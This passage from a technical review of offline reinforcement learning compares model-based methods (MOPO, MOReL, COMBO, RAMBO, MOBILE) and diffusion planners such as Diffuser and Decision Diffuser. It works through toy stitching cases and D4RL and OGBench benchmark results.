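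The problem is worse for the D4RL robots because their physics is deterministic. Even a very narrow Gaussian distribution has a total variation distance of 1 from the true next state, so the theoretical penalty would be 99 at every step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues also derive a gentler penalty, proportional to the distance between the predicted and real next states. It requires a limit on how quickly V changes from one state to the next, which is generally impossible to check. The constants in Fonteneau and colleagues' method for chaining logged transitions generally can't be checked either.

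In practice, MOPO uses a heuristic for u and a value of λ chosen by tuning. It trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict held-out transitions best. Each network predicts a standard deviation for every coordinate of the next state and for the reward. MOPO combines each network's standard deviations into one number and uses the largest of the five numbers as u. About 95 per cent of each training batch comes from rollouts and the rest from the log. For most logs, Yu, Thomas and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length, and reported the combination with the best final score. Measuring that score requires running the policies in the simulator.

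The guarantee does not strictly hold for this version. The theory also assumes rollouts that continue indefinitely. That gap between theory and practice mattered when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, because penalty-based methods then failed on most logs.

The heuristic seems reasonable on the logs where Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested it. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it, but returns varied much less between training runs with the penalty. Using the model's true error as the penalty raised the return to 6,984. On Walker2d medium-replay, the penalty raised the return from 1,421 to 1,916, but this gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

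### Case C in the model

Case C's route passes through two unlogged states, p and q. If a three-step rollout from m goes through p and q and lands on m′, it adds three transitions to the training data, each with a penalty. The log already contains the step from m′ to g, which is worth 10, so Bellman updates can carry that value back to s0.

The table shows the value of the best action in each state if every unlogged step receives the same penalty λu and the discount is 0.9.

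| State | No penalty | Penalty of 1 a step | Penalty of 3 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| p | 8.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| m | 7.29 | 4.58 | 0 |
| s0 | 6.56 | 4.12 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, going to p has a value of −0.84, so the policy goes to x instead and earns nothing. With a penalty below about 2.7 a step, the policy takes the route. If the model is right, it then earns the full 6.56 in the real environment, because the penalty applies only in training.

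The rollouts must have at least three steps. Two-step rollouts from m end at q, and no rollout can start there because q is not in the log. With one-step rollouts, MOPO could solve Case B but not Case C.

MOPO doesn't need an inverse dynamics model or a chosen target, but it also doesn't search specifically for actions that lead to m′. The policy has to find the right three actions by varying its behaviour, which soft actor-critic encourages with a bonus for randomness. This becomes harder with more joints and longer gaps.

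If no logged trajectory touched a wall between m and m′, all the networks may predict free movement there with small standard deviations. The penalty would then be small, and the policy would learn to walk into the wall.

### MOReL's cut-off

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar method at the same time, but with a hard limit. It classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is guaranteed to be below a threshold. Known pairs keep their normal reward. Unknown pairs lead to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

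In practice, MOReL trains four networks to predict the next state from a state-action pair. If the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a tunable threshold, MOReL treats the state-action pair as unknown.

In Case C, MOReL lets the policy use the full value of 6.56 if all three unlogged steps count as known. If any of them does not, the rollout ends there and the policy loses the route. MOPO instead subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to that step's uncertainty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to states the data covers well.

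MOReL's guarantee depends on when the best policy first takes an unknown action. Leaving aside errors that shrink with more data or computation, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

(2r_max/(1 − γ)) · (average of γᵀ),

where T is the number of steps before that action. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is about 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can improve on their guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOPO and MOReL both assume that the reward function is known, although MOPO's practical version predicts rewards.

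Policies trained in a model without safeguards did better than one might expect, matching two earlier model-free offline methods on logs from a partly trained policy. But they often got worse after a few hundred updates, whereas MOReL's policies kept improving almost steadily. As the theory predicts, the return in MOReL's pessimistic model never rose substantially above the return in the real environment.

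The idea is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unreliable regions with an absorbing state like HALT, but gives that state a reward of 0, which is milder than MOReL's penalty. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending the rollout could even yield a higher return than continuing.

### COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE

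*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) does not use uncertainty estimates. It extends conservative Q-learning to rollouts by lowering Q-values on state-action pairs from the model and raising them on pairs from the log. With a table of values and rollouts from the current policy, the formula lowers the target for every unlogged pair by the same amount, β/(1 − f), where β is the strength of the penalty and f is the share of logged data in training. With β = 1 and f = 0.5, the target in Case C falls by 2 for each unlogged step and m still has a value of 1.87, so the policy takes the route. The penalty is the same whether the model predicts a step well or badly, but the method does not need networks that can estimate their own accuracy. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with β large enough, the estimated value averaged over starting states does not exceed the true one. They also choose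 their settings without running policies in the simulator, by picking those that give rollouts the lowest Q-values relative to the log.

RAMBO, from Rigter and others, makes the model itself pessimistic. Sims and colleagues describe it as an adversarial game between the policy and the model. Training improves the policy's return in the model while adjusting the model to reduce that return, but the model must still fit the logged transitions. In Case C, no logged transition shows where the three unlogged steps lead, so the adjusted model can predict that they lead to worthless states. The route keeps its value in the model only if the network cannot change those predictions without making its predictions for similar logged transitions less accurate.

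In MOBILE, each dynamics network predicts a next state, the Q-network estimates that state's value, and the penalty grows with the spread of these estimates. Suppose two dynamics networks predict next states that are 0.5 apart. If both states have a value of 9, MOBILE applies no penalty. If one lies beyond a wall and has a value of 0, the penalty is large. A measure based on distance alone would treat the two cases alike. This penalty follows the telescoping lemma more closely than MOPO's heuristic does, because G is itself a difference in value. The weakness of MOBILE's penalty is that the values come from a Q-network that is still learning.

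### Results on D4RL

The table gives the normalised scores that the original papers reported, with MBPO standing for MOPO's starting point without a penalty.

| Log | Cloning | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 25.6 | 38.8 |
| Hopper random | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 17.9 |
| Walker2d random | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 37.3 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.1 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 54.2 |
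| Hopper medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 97.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 89.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 11.3 | 22.2 | 39.0 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 90.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.1 |
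| Walker2d medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 | 103.3 |
| Average | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 66.8 |

MOPO did best on the three medium-replay logs, where it beat every model-free method in the original comparison. It was weak on the narrow medium logs. On Walker2d medium it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy, scored 81.3. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspect that the actions in these logs vary too little for a model to learn what other actions would do. On Hopper medium-expert, MOPO did much worse than cloning and worse than MBPO, so MOPO's penalty seems to have hurt.

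The tasks in D4RL's Adroit suite, where a simulated hand handles a pen or a hammer, have rare rewards and narrow data. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested MOPO on them in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On expert data, even a carefully tuned version scored 50.6 with the pen and 23.3 with the hammer, while conservative Q-learning scored 107.0 and 86.7. They suspect the learned model fails to capture the rare rewards.

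### Why MOPO's scores differ between papers

In a comparison that Sims and colleagues published in 2024, MOPO scores 81.6 on Hopper medium-expert, up from 23.7, and its average over the twelve logs rises from 36.7 to 70.3. COMBO's scores are unchanged from 2021, so MOPO moves from 30 points behind COMBO on average to slightly ahead.

Changing only the settings can produce a gap this large. Lu and colleagues ran MOPO with its original settings on the original version of the D4RL logs and got 24.9 on Hopper medium-expert, close to the published score. They then used an automatic search to choose the penalty type, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks for each log. On Hopper medium-expert, the search kept MOPO's penalty but chose twelve networks, 43-step rollouts and a λ of about 39, and the score rose to 105.8. MOPO's original search had tried no value above 5 for either λ or the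 rollout length.

On the medium logs, the score also rose from 17.3 to 69.3 on Hopper and from about 0 to 79.7 on Walker2d, but it stayed at about 46 on HalfCheetah. A lack of variety in the data therefore cannot fully explain the low scores.

The average across all twelve logs rose from 34.2 to 65.2. About half of that gain came from a single configuration used on every log, which averaged 49.0 with 20-step rollouts, a different uncertainty measure and a λ adjusted automatically during training. The other half came from choosing settings separately for each log, which again required the simulator.

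The logs changed too. Cloning has few settings to tune, yet its score on Hopper medium-expert is 111.9 in MOPO's 2020 comparison and 53.9 in the 2024 comparison. Lu and colleagues note that Kidambi and colleagues used a later version of the logs with better data, which makes MOReL's lead over MOPO in the table above hard to interpret. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. MOPO's 67.5 on Hopper medium-replay had a standard deviation of 24.7.

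In the 2024 comparison, MOBILE has the highest average score of any method, 80.0, and RAMBO averages 67.7. EDAC, which trains an ensemble of Q-networks and no dynamics model, averages 76.0, so a learned model is not necessary for a high score on these logs.

### Which uncertainty measures work

MOPO's u is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, so it ignores disagreement between the networks. Suppose two networks predict next states of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. MOPO's measure is 0.1, although at least one of the networks must be badly wrong. MOReL's measure is the distance between the predictions, which is 1. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble combines both sources of uncertainty:

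√(average of σ² + variance of the predictions) = √(0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.51.

Lu and colleagues tested how well such measures track the model's true error. In one test, they trained the networks on one log and checked their predictions on logs from other policies. In the other, they trained policies in the model without any penalty, selected the ones whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed each step of their rollouts in the simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a measure orders the predictions exactly by their error and 0 means there is no relation.

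| Measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One network against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

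The ensemble standard deviation did best, but only slightly better than MOPO's and MOReL's measures. The measures in the last two rows, which compare whole predicted distributions, did badly almost everywhere. On HalfCheetah, every useful measure detected the errors on other logs much better than the errors that policies had exploited, which are the ones that most need a penalty.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues judged MOPO's measure more harshly. They fitted a straight line between the measure and the true error on two tasks that require new behaviour, and found that the measure predicted the error poorly. The two results are compatible, because for the exploiting policies on Hopper the measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 but a linear correlation of only 0.48. It ranked predictions fairly well but was worse at estimating the size of their errors, and MOPO subtracts that estimate from the reward.

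Lu and colleagues also found that errors come in spikes along a rollout rather than simply growing, and that predictions can return to realistic states after a spike. This may explain why rollouts of more than 40 steps worked when λ was high enough to keep the policy away from the spikes. The measures were also better at detecting prediction errors than at detecting distance from the log. This is an advantage for stitching, because the states p and q in Case C are far from the log by construction, and a penalty on distance would discourage the route even if the model predicted it perfectly.

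Better networks may make ensembles unnecessary. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) notes that the usual networks predict each coordinate of the next state independently. If a state stores an angle as its sine and cosine, independent predictions can produce a pair that matches no angle. The paper's model predicts one coordinate at a time, using the earlier ones as inputs for the later ones. In a deterministic environment, any spread in a model's predictions comes from what the model has not learned, so a single model can supply the penalty if its spread matches its errors. When used in MOPO, one such model outperformed ensembles on D4RL.

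## The view that whole trajectories should be generated

A dynamics model that predicts one step at a time must use its own predictions as inputs to look further ahead, so its errors can compound. Diffuser, introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022), predicts all the steps of a plan together, so errors do not compound along the plan in this way.

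Proponents of this view also object to searching a learned model for the action sequence with the highest reward. Such a search tends to find sequences that exploit the model's errors, much as an attacker finds inputs that fool an image classifier. Janner, Du and colleagues instead train a model, Diffuser, whose samples are themselves plans. When they used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside a standard planner, it did no better than random, so they credit its success to combining modelling with planning, not to more accurate prediction.

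Generating states in time order is also poorly suited to planning. At a junction, whether the next state should be to the left or the right depends on the goal, which comes last in the trajectory.

### The Trajectory Transformer

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) had already modelled whole trajectories, but one number at a time. Its Trajectory Transformer sorts each coordinate of the states, actions and rewards into bins, turning a trajectory into a string of symbols. A Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it. Each step in Hopper takes 15 symbols, with 11 for the state, 3 for the action and 1 for the reward.

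The method plans with beam search, which extends several partial trajectories at once and keeps those with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted future return. The agent then takes the first action and searches again.

The Trajectory Transformer takes its own predictions as input, yet it stayed accurate for 100 steps on a simulated humanoid, while a tuned ensemble of one-step models stayed accurate for a few dozen. A version that could look back only one step did about as well, so long memory does not explain this accuracy. Janner, Li and Levine credit the architecture and its prediction of one coordinate at a time.

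In AntMaze, where rewards are rare, the model's own return estimates were too uninformative to guide the search. When the planner instead used a Q-function from implicit Q-learning, it averaged 84.0 across five AntMaze datasets, compared with 63.2 for implicit Q-learning alone.

Diffuser also models whole trajectories, but it generates all the steps at once and uses continuous numbers instead of bins. It leaves rewards out of the model, so one trained model can serve several tasks.

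### How diffusion works

A diffusion model generates data by learning to remove noise. Training takes a logged trajectory τ⁰, picks a noise level i between 1 and N at random, and mixes the trajectory with random noise ε:

τⁱ = √c · τ⁰ + √(1 − c) · ε.

The number c depends on the noise level. It is close to 1 at the lowest level, where the trajectory is almost intact, and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing but noise remains. A network ε_θ receives the noisy trajectory and the noise level and predicts the noise. Its loss is

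L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²,

a squared error that Diffuser takes over from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

For example, suppose one entry of the trajectory is 2, c is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy entry is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the network correctly predicts the noise as 0.5, the original entry is (1.9 − 0.3)/0.8 = 2. The noise can't be determined from the noisy entry alone, so the network has to rely on the neighbouring entries and on what logged trajectories usually look like.

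Sampling runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise at level N. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes part of it, adds a little fresh noise and moves down one level. After N steps, the result is a new, clean trajectory that resembles those in the log. Diffuser uses 20 levels for the walking robots and 100 for stacking blocks.

Sampling in small steps lets a diffusion model produce one of several routes instead of their average. Suppose half the logged trajectories pass a pillar on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A model that predicts a single average sends the robot into the pillar. The diffusion network's prediction from pure noise is also close to 0, but the sampler moves only slightly towards it, and chance pushes the plan to one side. At the noise level where c is 0.5, a noisy value of 0.5 makes the right-hand route about four times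 as likely as the left. Later predictions move closer to +1, and the finished plan passes the pillar on the right.

Diffusion therefore runs repeatedly on its own output, but each pass revises the whole plan, and the number of passes need not grow with the plan's length.

### A plan as a table

Diffuser represents a plan as a table with one column for each time step. Each column holds the state in its upper rows and the action in its lower rows, so the model generates both in the same way. The network consists of temporal convolutions, which compute each column's output from nearby columns and use the same weights at every time step. The plan's length can therefore be changed after training, because a wider table of noise produces a longer plan.

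The convolutions also explain how Diffuser might join trajectories. In Case A, where the two logged trajectories share a state m, the best plan is s0, m, g. A window covering two columns contains either s0 and m, a pair from Log 1, or m and g, a pair from Log 2. Each window of the plan therefore matches the training data, even though no logged trajectory contains the whole plan. A window of three columns would contain the entire plan, which is not in the logs. Local windows thus favour joining, while repeated denoising steps keep the plan coherent by carrying information from one end to the other.

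The actual network stacks twelve convolutions, so its window is much wider than two columns. Janner, Du and colleagues show that a model trained only on straight-line movements can generate V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they cross. The two lines share a state, as in Case A.

### Steering the plan

Left alone, Diffuser generates plans that are about as good as the log. To get better ones, Janner, Du and colleagues train a second network J that predicts the return of a noisy trajectory. At each denoising step, they shift the mean of the next sample in the direction that raises the predicted return:

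new mean = mean + α · variance · gradient of J,

where α sets the strength. If an entry has a mean of 1, a variance of 0.2 and a gradient of 3, then α = 0.1 moves the mean to 1.06.

Approximately, this samples each plan with a probability proportional to

p(τ) · exp(α · J(τ)),

where p(τ) is its probability under the unguided model. A good plan that is rare in the log can remain rare. With α = 1, a plan that earns 2 more than another gains a factor of e², about 7.4. If it was 100 times less likely to begin with, the sampler still picks it only about 7 per cent of the time.

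For tasks with a goal, Diffuser uses inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture. After every denoising step, Diffuser writes the current state into the first column and the goal into the last, and the model generates the columns between them. DiffStitch, by Li and colleagues, fills gaps in the same way, but during data preparation.

Diffuser usually carries out only the first action of a plan, then generates a new plan from the state it actually reached. This keeps small execution errors from adding up over the whole task, but the agent has to plan at every step.

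### Case C as a plan

In Case C, the route runs from s0 through m, two unlogged states p and q, and m′ to g. Diffuser can search for it by inpainting a six-column table with s0 in the first column and g in the last. The early denoising steps produce a rough path, and later ones refine it into moves that resemble those in the log. The moves from s0 to m and from m′ to g are easy to generate because the log contains them.

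Diffuser's network has to generalise to fill in the middle, just as MOPO's dynamics model has to generalise to unfamiliar inputs. If the log contains similar movements elsewhere, the network may place p and q at sensible distances between m and m′ and add the actions that usually go with such movements. But the convolutions share weights only across time, not across places, so p and q are still unfamiliar inputs.

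Like a DiffStitch bridge, the plan must have a suitable length. A table with five columns forces a jump, and one with nine leaves three spare steps to fill with a detour or waiting. In *HorizonFlow*, Oh, Jang and Lee (2026) point out that once both ends are fixed, choosing the plan's length amounts to guessing the travel time. Their planner starts with only the two ends and inserts steps as it generates the plan, so the length is determined during generation.

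Guidance by return does not require a fixed goal, but whether it produces a stitched plan depends on what J has learned. J was trained on trajectories from s0 that earned nothing and trajectories to g that earned 10, but never on a plan that combines the two. If its predictions depend on the last column, its gradient pulls the plan towards g. If they depend on the first column, the gradient does not move the plan off the logged route to x.

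### Plausible plans and possible plans

Diffuser's loss and sampler don't check that the action in one column leads to the state in the next. The network learns from real trajectories, which obey the environment's dynamics, so its samples tend to obey them too, but they may not where the data are sparse. Like a MOPO rollout, a plan may then run through a wall that no logged trajectory touched, and Diffuser lacks MOPO's uncertainty penalty to discourage this. Its samples stay close to the logged data by default, but guidance or a fixed goal can pull them away.

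*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes the same problem in planners that generate many candidate plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The value estimate does not measure whether the agent can carry out the plan, so the chosen plan may begin with an impossible step. Replanning helps little, because the agent acts on the first step before it replans.

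One remedy is to add a dynamics model back. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) gives more weight to plans that agree with a learned dynamics model, with a setting that balances this agreement against the planner's preferences. However, the dynamics model is trained on the same log as the planner, so it can also miss a wall that the planner misses.

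According to *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025), a plan in the early denoising steps should be physically impossible, because it is still mostly noise. Forcing it to obey the dynamics at that point gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

*SAD-Flower* (2025) compared Diffuser, Decision Diffuser and several planners with added safety constraints. All of them had trouble producing plans consistent with the dynamics of the walking robots.

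### Decision Diffuser

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduce Decision Diffuser, which generates only the states and then uses an inverse dynamics model to supply the next action. They argue that joint torques change abruptly from step to step and are hard for a diffusion model to predict, while states change smoothly.

A block-pushing experiment supports this. When the actions were changes of position, which are smooth, generating them along with the states worked about as well as using an inverse dynamics model, with success rates of 87.3 and 87.8 per cent. When the actions were torques, the success rate was 71.8 per cent with generated actions and 84.7 per cent with the inverse dynamics model.

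Decision Diffuser also drops the separate return predictor. During training, the network receives each trajectory's return as an extra input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but a quarter of the time a blank replaces it. The network thus learns to predict noise both with and without the return. At test time, the method asks for a return of 1 and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

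noise estimate = blank + ω · (with return − blank).

If the predictions are 0.2 without the return and 0.5 with it, then ω = 1.6 gives 0.2 + 1.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.68. Ajay and colleagues call this classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, and use values of ω between 1.2 and 1.8. They also halve the variance of the noise added at each sampling step, which makes the sampler produce likelier plans more often. On Hopper medium-expert, halving the variance gave a score of 111.8, compared with 107.1 at full variance and 104.3 with no added noise.

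Ajay and colleagues suggest that this procedure achieves what repeated Bellman updates achieve, without learning values. In their demonstration, 500 trajectories ran from A to B and another 500 from B to C, and the reward rose as the agent got closer to C. Starting from A, Decision Diffuser joined the two kinds of trajectory into nearly straight paths. This is again Case A, since all the trajectories pass through B. In Case C, the network would have to combine s0 with a return of 1, a pairing that never occurs in the log, and the inverse dynamics model would have to connect states it has never seen. Ajay and colleagues warn that the inverse model can fail when consecutive states in a plan don't resemble logged ones.

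Asking for a high return also causes problems when outcomes depend on chance, because the plan can include a lucky outcome that the agent can't control. Ajay and colleagues replaced some of the actions in the block-pushing task with random ones. With no random actions, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time and conservative Q-learning 73.2 per cent. With 5 per cent random actions, the rates were 77.3 and 61.8 per cent. With 15 per cent, they were 41.3 and 42.2 per cent, so Decision Diffuser's advantage had disappeared.

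### The first results

Diffuser's strongest results came from D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, where the agent receives a reward only at the goal and may need hundreds of steps to reach it. The table gives the normalised scores that Janner, Du and colleagues published. The planner in the second column uses the true dynamics to search for good action sequences.

| Maze | Planner with true dynamics | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Diffuser |
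|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33.2 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 113.9 |
| Medium | 10.2 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 121.5 |
| Large | 5.1 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 123.0 |
| Average with a new random goal each time | 21.5 | – | 16.9 | 129.4 |

The planner with perfect knowledge of the maze failed because almost every action sequence it tried received no reward. When the goal changed from trial to trial, Diffuser scored even higher than it had with a fixed goal, while implicit Q-learning lost most of its score. Diffuser needed no retraining for this, only a different goal in the last column of its trajectory array.

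The comparison made value learning look weaker than it is. Diffusion Q-learning trains a diffusion model to output single actions and uses a critic to favour the better ones. A later replication averaged 159.8 on the first three mazes, compared with 119.5 for Diffuser.

The block-stacking experiments tested whether one model could handle new tasks. A robot arm had to build a tower, build one in a given order, or move blocks to match a reference arrangement. The training data were 10,000 demonstrations. Diffuser used the same trained model for all three tasks, changing only the guidance, and scored 58.7, 45.6 and 58.9 out of 100. Conservative Q-learning scored 24.4 on the first task and 0 on the other two. Decision Diffuser later scored 58.0 and 62.7 on the second and third.

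On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the approaches scored similarly. Diffuser averaged 77.5, conservative Q-learning 77.6, implicit Q-learning 77.0, the Trajectory Transformer 78.9 and Decision Diffuser 81.8.

On AntMaze's medium and large mazes, Diffuser averaged only 13.3 and Decision Diffuser 3.0, while implicit Q-learning averaged 57.1. The routes are similar to those in the two-dimensional mazes, but the agent also has to make the robot walk.

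### The cost of planning

An ordinary policy network needs one pass to choose an action, whereas Decision Diffuser needed 100 denoising steps and averaged 1.26 seconds per action. At that speed, an episode of 1,000 actions takes 21 minutes. The Trajectory Transformer could also take several seconds per action. Hepburn and Montana cited Diffuser's slowness as a reason it was of limited use in the real world.

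Janner, Du and colleagues found a partial solution. Consecutive plans are similar, so they add a little noise to the previous plan and denoise that, instead of starting from pure noise. On Walker2d medium-expert, a tenth of the usual denoising steps cost Diffuser little performance. Ajay and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper:

| Denoising steps per action | Time per action (seconds) | Loss of performance |
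|---|---|---|
| 100, from pure noise | 1.26 | – |
| 40, from the previous plan | 0.48 | none |
| 20, from the previous plan | 0.21 | minimal |
| 5, from the previous plan | 0.06 | under 20% |

Another approach trains a second model to imitate the whole denoising process in one step. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a version of Diffuser trained this way, which was fast but earned considerably lower returns. *Muninn* (2026) and *Amortizing Trajectory Diffusion with Keyed Drift Fields* (2026) also aim to make trajectory diffusion faster.

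### Which design choices matter

The early planners differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell from their scores why they worked. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on D4RL. They searched for the best combination of design choices and then changed one choice at a time.

- **Actions.** Generating only states and using an inverse dynamics model was clearly better in AntMaze and in the kitchen tasks. In the two-dimensional mazes, where control is simple, it made little difference.
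- **Spacing.** Planning every few steps instead of every step helped almost everywhere, since the same number of columns then reaches further ahead.
- **Network.** A Transformer did better than a convolutional network on eight of nine tasks. One layer was too few for all but the simplest maze, but adding more layers did not always help.
- **Guidance.** Generating many unguided plans and picking the best with a critic worked best overall, although classifier-free guidance was slightly ahead in the kitchen tasks.

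Lu, Han and colleagues suspect that selection works well when the logs contain many near-optimal trajectories, as the maze logs do. Most behaviour in the kitchen logs is suboptimal, so there are fewer good plans to pick from.

The result for the Transformer is hard to reconcile with the argument from local consistency, because a Transformer can connect any two columns directly. In the kitchen tasks, it attended mainly to states about 25 steps away, whether the plan contained every state or every fourth one. However, D4RL's maze tests seldom require joining trajectories, so a wide window does little harm there.

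The best combination, called Diffusion Veteran, averaged 83.2 on the medium and large AntMaze logs, so the earlier failures there came from design choices and not from the idea of generating plans. Diffusion Veteran's critic learns from the returns of logged trajectories, without bootstrapping. But, as with MOPO, the search for the best settings relied on the simulator.

### Planners and policies in 2026

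An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, compared a planner based on Diffusion Veteran with a policy based on diffusion Q-learning, using the same noise schedule for both. They then combined them at the point where the planner turns its next state g into an action. An inverse dynamics model that learned from the log chooses an action a in proportion to

(probability that a leads from s to g) × (frequency of a at s in the log).

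Several actions may lead to g, and how often each appears in the log does not indicate its value. An and Zhou replace the second factor with the probability that the value-trained policy gives to a. Suppose two actions reach g equally well, and the log contains them in proportions of 80 to 20. If the policy gives them probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, the combined agent takes the second action 80 per cent of the time.

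One version of the method combines the existing networks at each denoising step, and another fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model. The table shows average normalised scores, with older methods for comparison.

| Logs | Implicit Q-learning | Diffuser | Value-trained policy | Planner | Combined, no extra training | Combined, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 77.0 | 77.5 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
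| AntMaze, medium and large (4) | 57.1 | 13.3 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Two-dimensional mazes (3) | 47.0 | 119.5 | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |

The planner and the policy scored nearly the same in the mazes, which weakens the claim that tasks with distant goals need explicit plans. On the walking robots, the policy scored 5.4 points higher than the planner, and the combination closed only about one point of that gap. Lu, Han and colleagues had found the same weakness of planning in locomotion and suggested that running fast requires little planning. Much of the fine-tuned version's gain in AntMaze came from one log, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8, while the gains on the other three were between 0.6 and 3.4.

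The standard D4RL tasks are saturated, so recent work on planners also includes results on OGBench, whose tasks are generally harder, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026). Oh and colleagues tested HorizonFlow on OGBench's navigation and camera-based manipulation tasks and on the two-dimensional mazes. HorizonFlow had the highest average score among the methods they compared. It generates several plans and chooses the one with the fewest steps, without using a value function. They acknowledge that a short plan may not be feasible, and they assume a deterministic environment.

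*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its planner succeeded more often when given more time to plan. With a single denoising step, the planner did about as well as hierarchical implicit Q-learning in similar time. Using twenty steps instead of one raised success by 11 points in a giant ant maze and by 25 points on a task with several household objects, but each decision took longer. Comparisons between such papers are unreliable because, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the papers often follow different evaluation protocols.

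## Do diffusion planners recombine trajectories or copy them?

In *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Stitching in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) find that the networks commonly used for diffusion planning often reproduce training examples instead of combining them. Diffuser and Decision Diffuser both joined logged trajectories in small demonstrations, which suggests that a planner trained on whole trajectories learns to combine them without being explicitly trained to, but Clark and Shkurti call such experiments toys.

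Every diffusion planner copies something, because the agent could not carry out movements unlike any in the logged data. Researchers disagree about how long the copied pieces are. A planner can assemble new routes if it copies a few steps at a time, but not if it copies whole trajectories.

### Counting new routes

Clark and Shkurti built tasks in which new routes are easy to recognise. In one maze, a point starts in the top left corner and moves right or down at each junction until it reaches the bottom right. A route is the set of junctions it passes. There are 705,421 possible routes, and the log contains 316 trajectories. If a generated plan's route matches no logged trajectory, the plan must combine parts of several. A similar check works for a robot arm that stacks six coloured cubes, where the log contains 100 of the 720 possible orders.

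They trained three networks on each task: Diffuser's U-Net, a Transformer, and their own Eq-Net, a plain stack of convolutions with small windows. Eq-Net produced more new routes in every environment where they made this comparison.

A harder test used a smaller maze and about 200 random walks between points on its edge. Clark and Shkurti fixed the first and last states of each plan to a start and a goal that never appeared together in a logged trajectory. The networks generated complete plans without replanning.

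| Network | Goal reached (%) | Different successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0 | 0 |
| U-Net, training data shifted in time | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Eq-Net with position labels | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Eq-Net | 83.8 | 116.8 |

On a real robot arm with only three logged trajectories, only one way of combining them completed the task. Eq-Net succeeded 77 per cent of the time, while the U-Net and the Transformer never did. In the mazes, however, the logged routes share their junctions, so the joins are close to Case A, and high scores there do not imply that Eq-Net could cross a gap between routes.

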